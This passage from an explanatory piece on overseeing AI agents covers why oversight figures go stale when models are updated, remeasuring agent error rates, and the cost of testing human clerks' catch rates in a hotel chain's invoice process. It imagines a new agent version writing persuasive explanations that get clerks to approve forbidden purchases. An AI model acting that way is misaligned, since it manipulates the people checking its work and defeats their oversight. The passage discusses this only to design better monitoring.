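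The objection that lists go out of date is harder to answer. Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite machines that surpassed people at chess and, under certain circumstances, at recognising faces. An organisation that uses AI agents may receive a new model every few months. A new version of the invoice agent might misread four amounts a month instead of 40, but also start writing explanations for forbidden purchases that convince the clerks to approve them.

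The hotel chain should therefore record which version of the agent each figure applies to, and treat the figure as doubtful when the version changes. Langer and colleagues also consider it essential to keep updating the design of oversight. Remeasuring the figure is fairly easy for automated checks, because the chain can run thousands of old invoices with known errors through the new version overnight.

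Testing people costs much more. To be reasonably sure of detecting a fall in the clerks' catch rate from 90 to 80 per cent, the hotel chain would need to plant about 200 errors before the update and another 200 after it. Few organisations could do this for every error class each time the vendor releases a new model. The chain could limit the full test to altered bank details, where a fall of that size would cost it another £10,000 a month.
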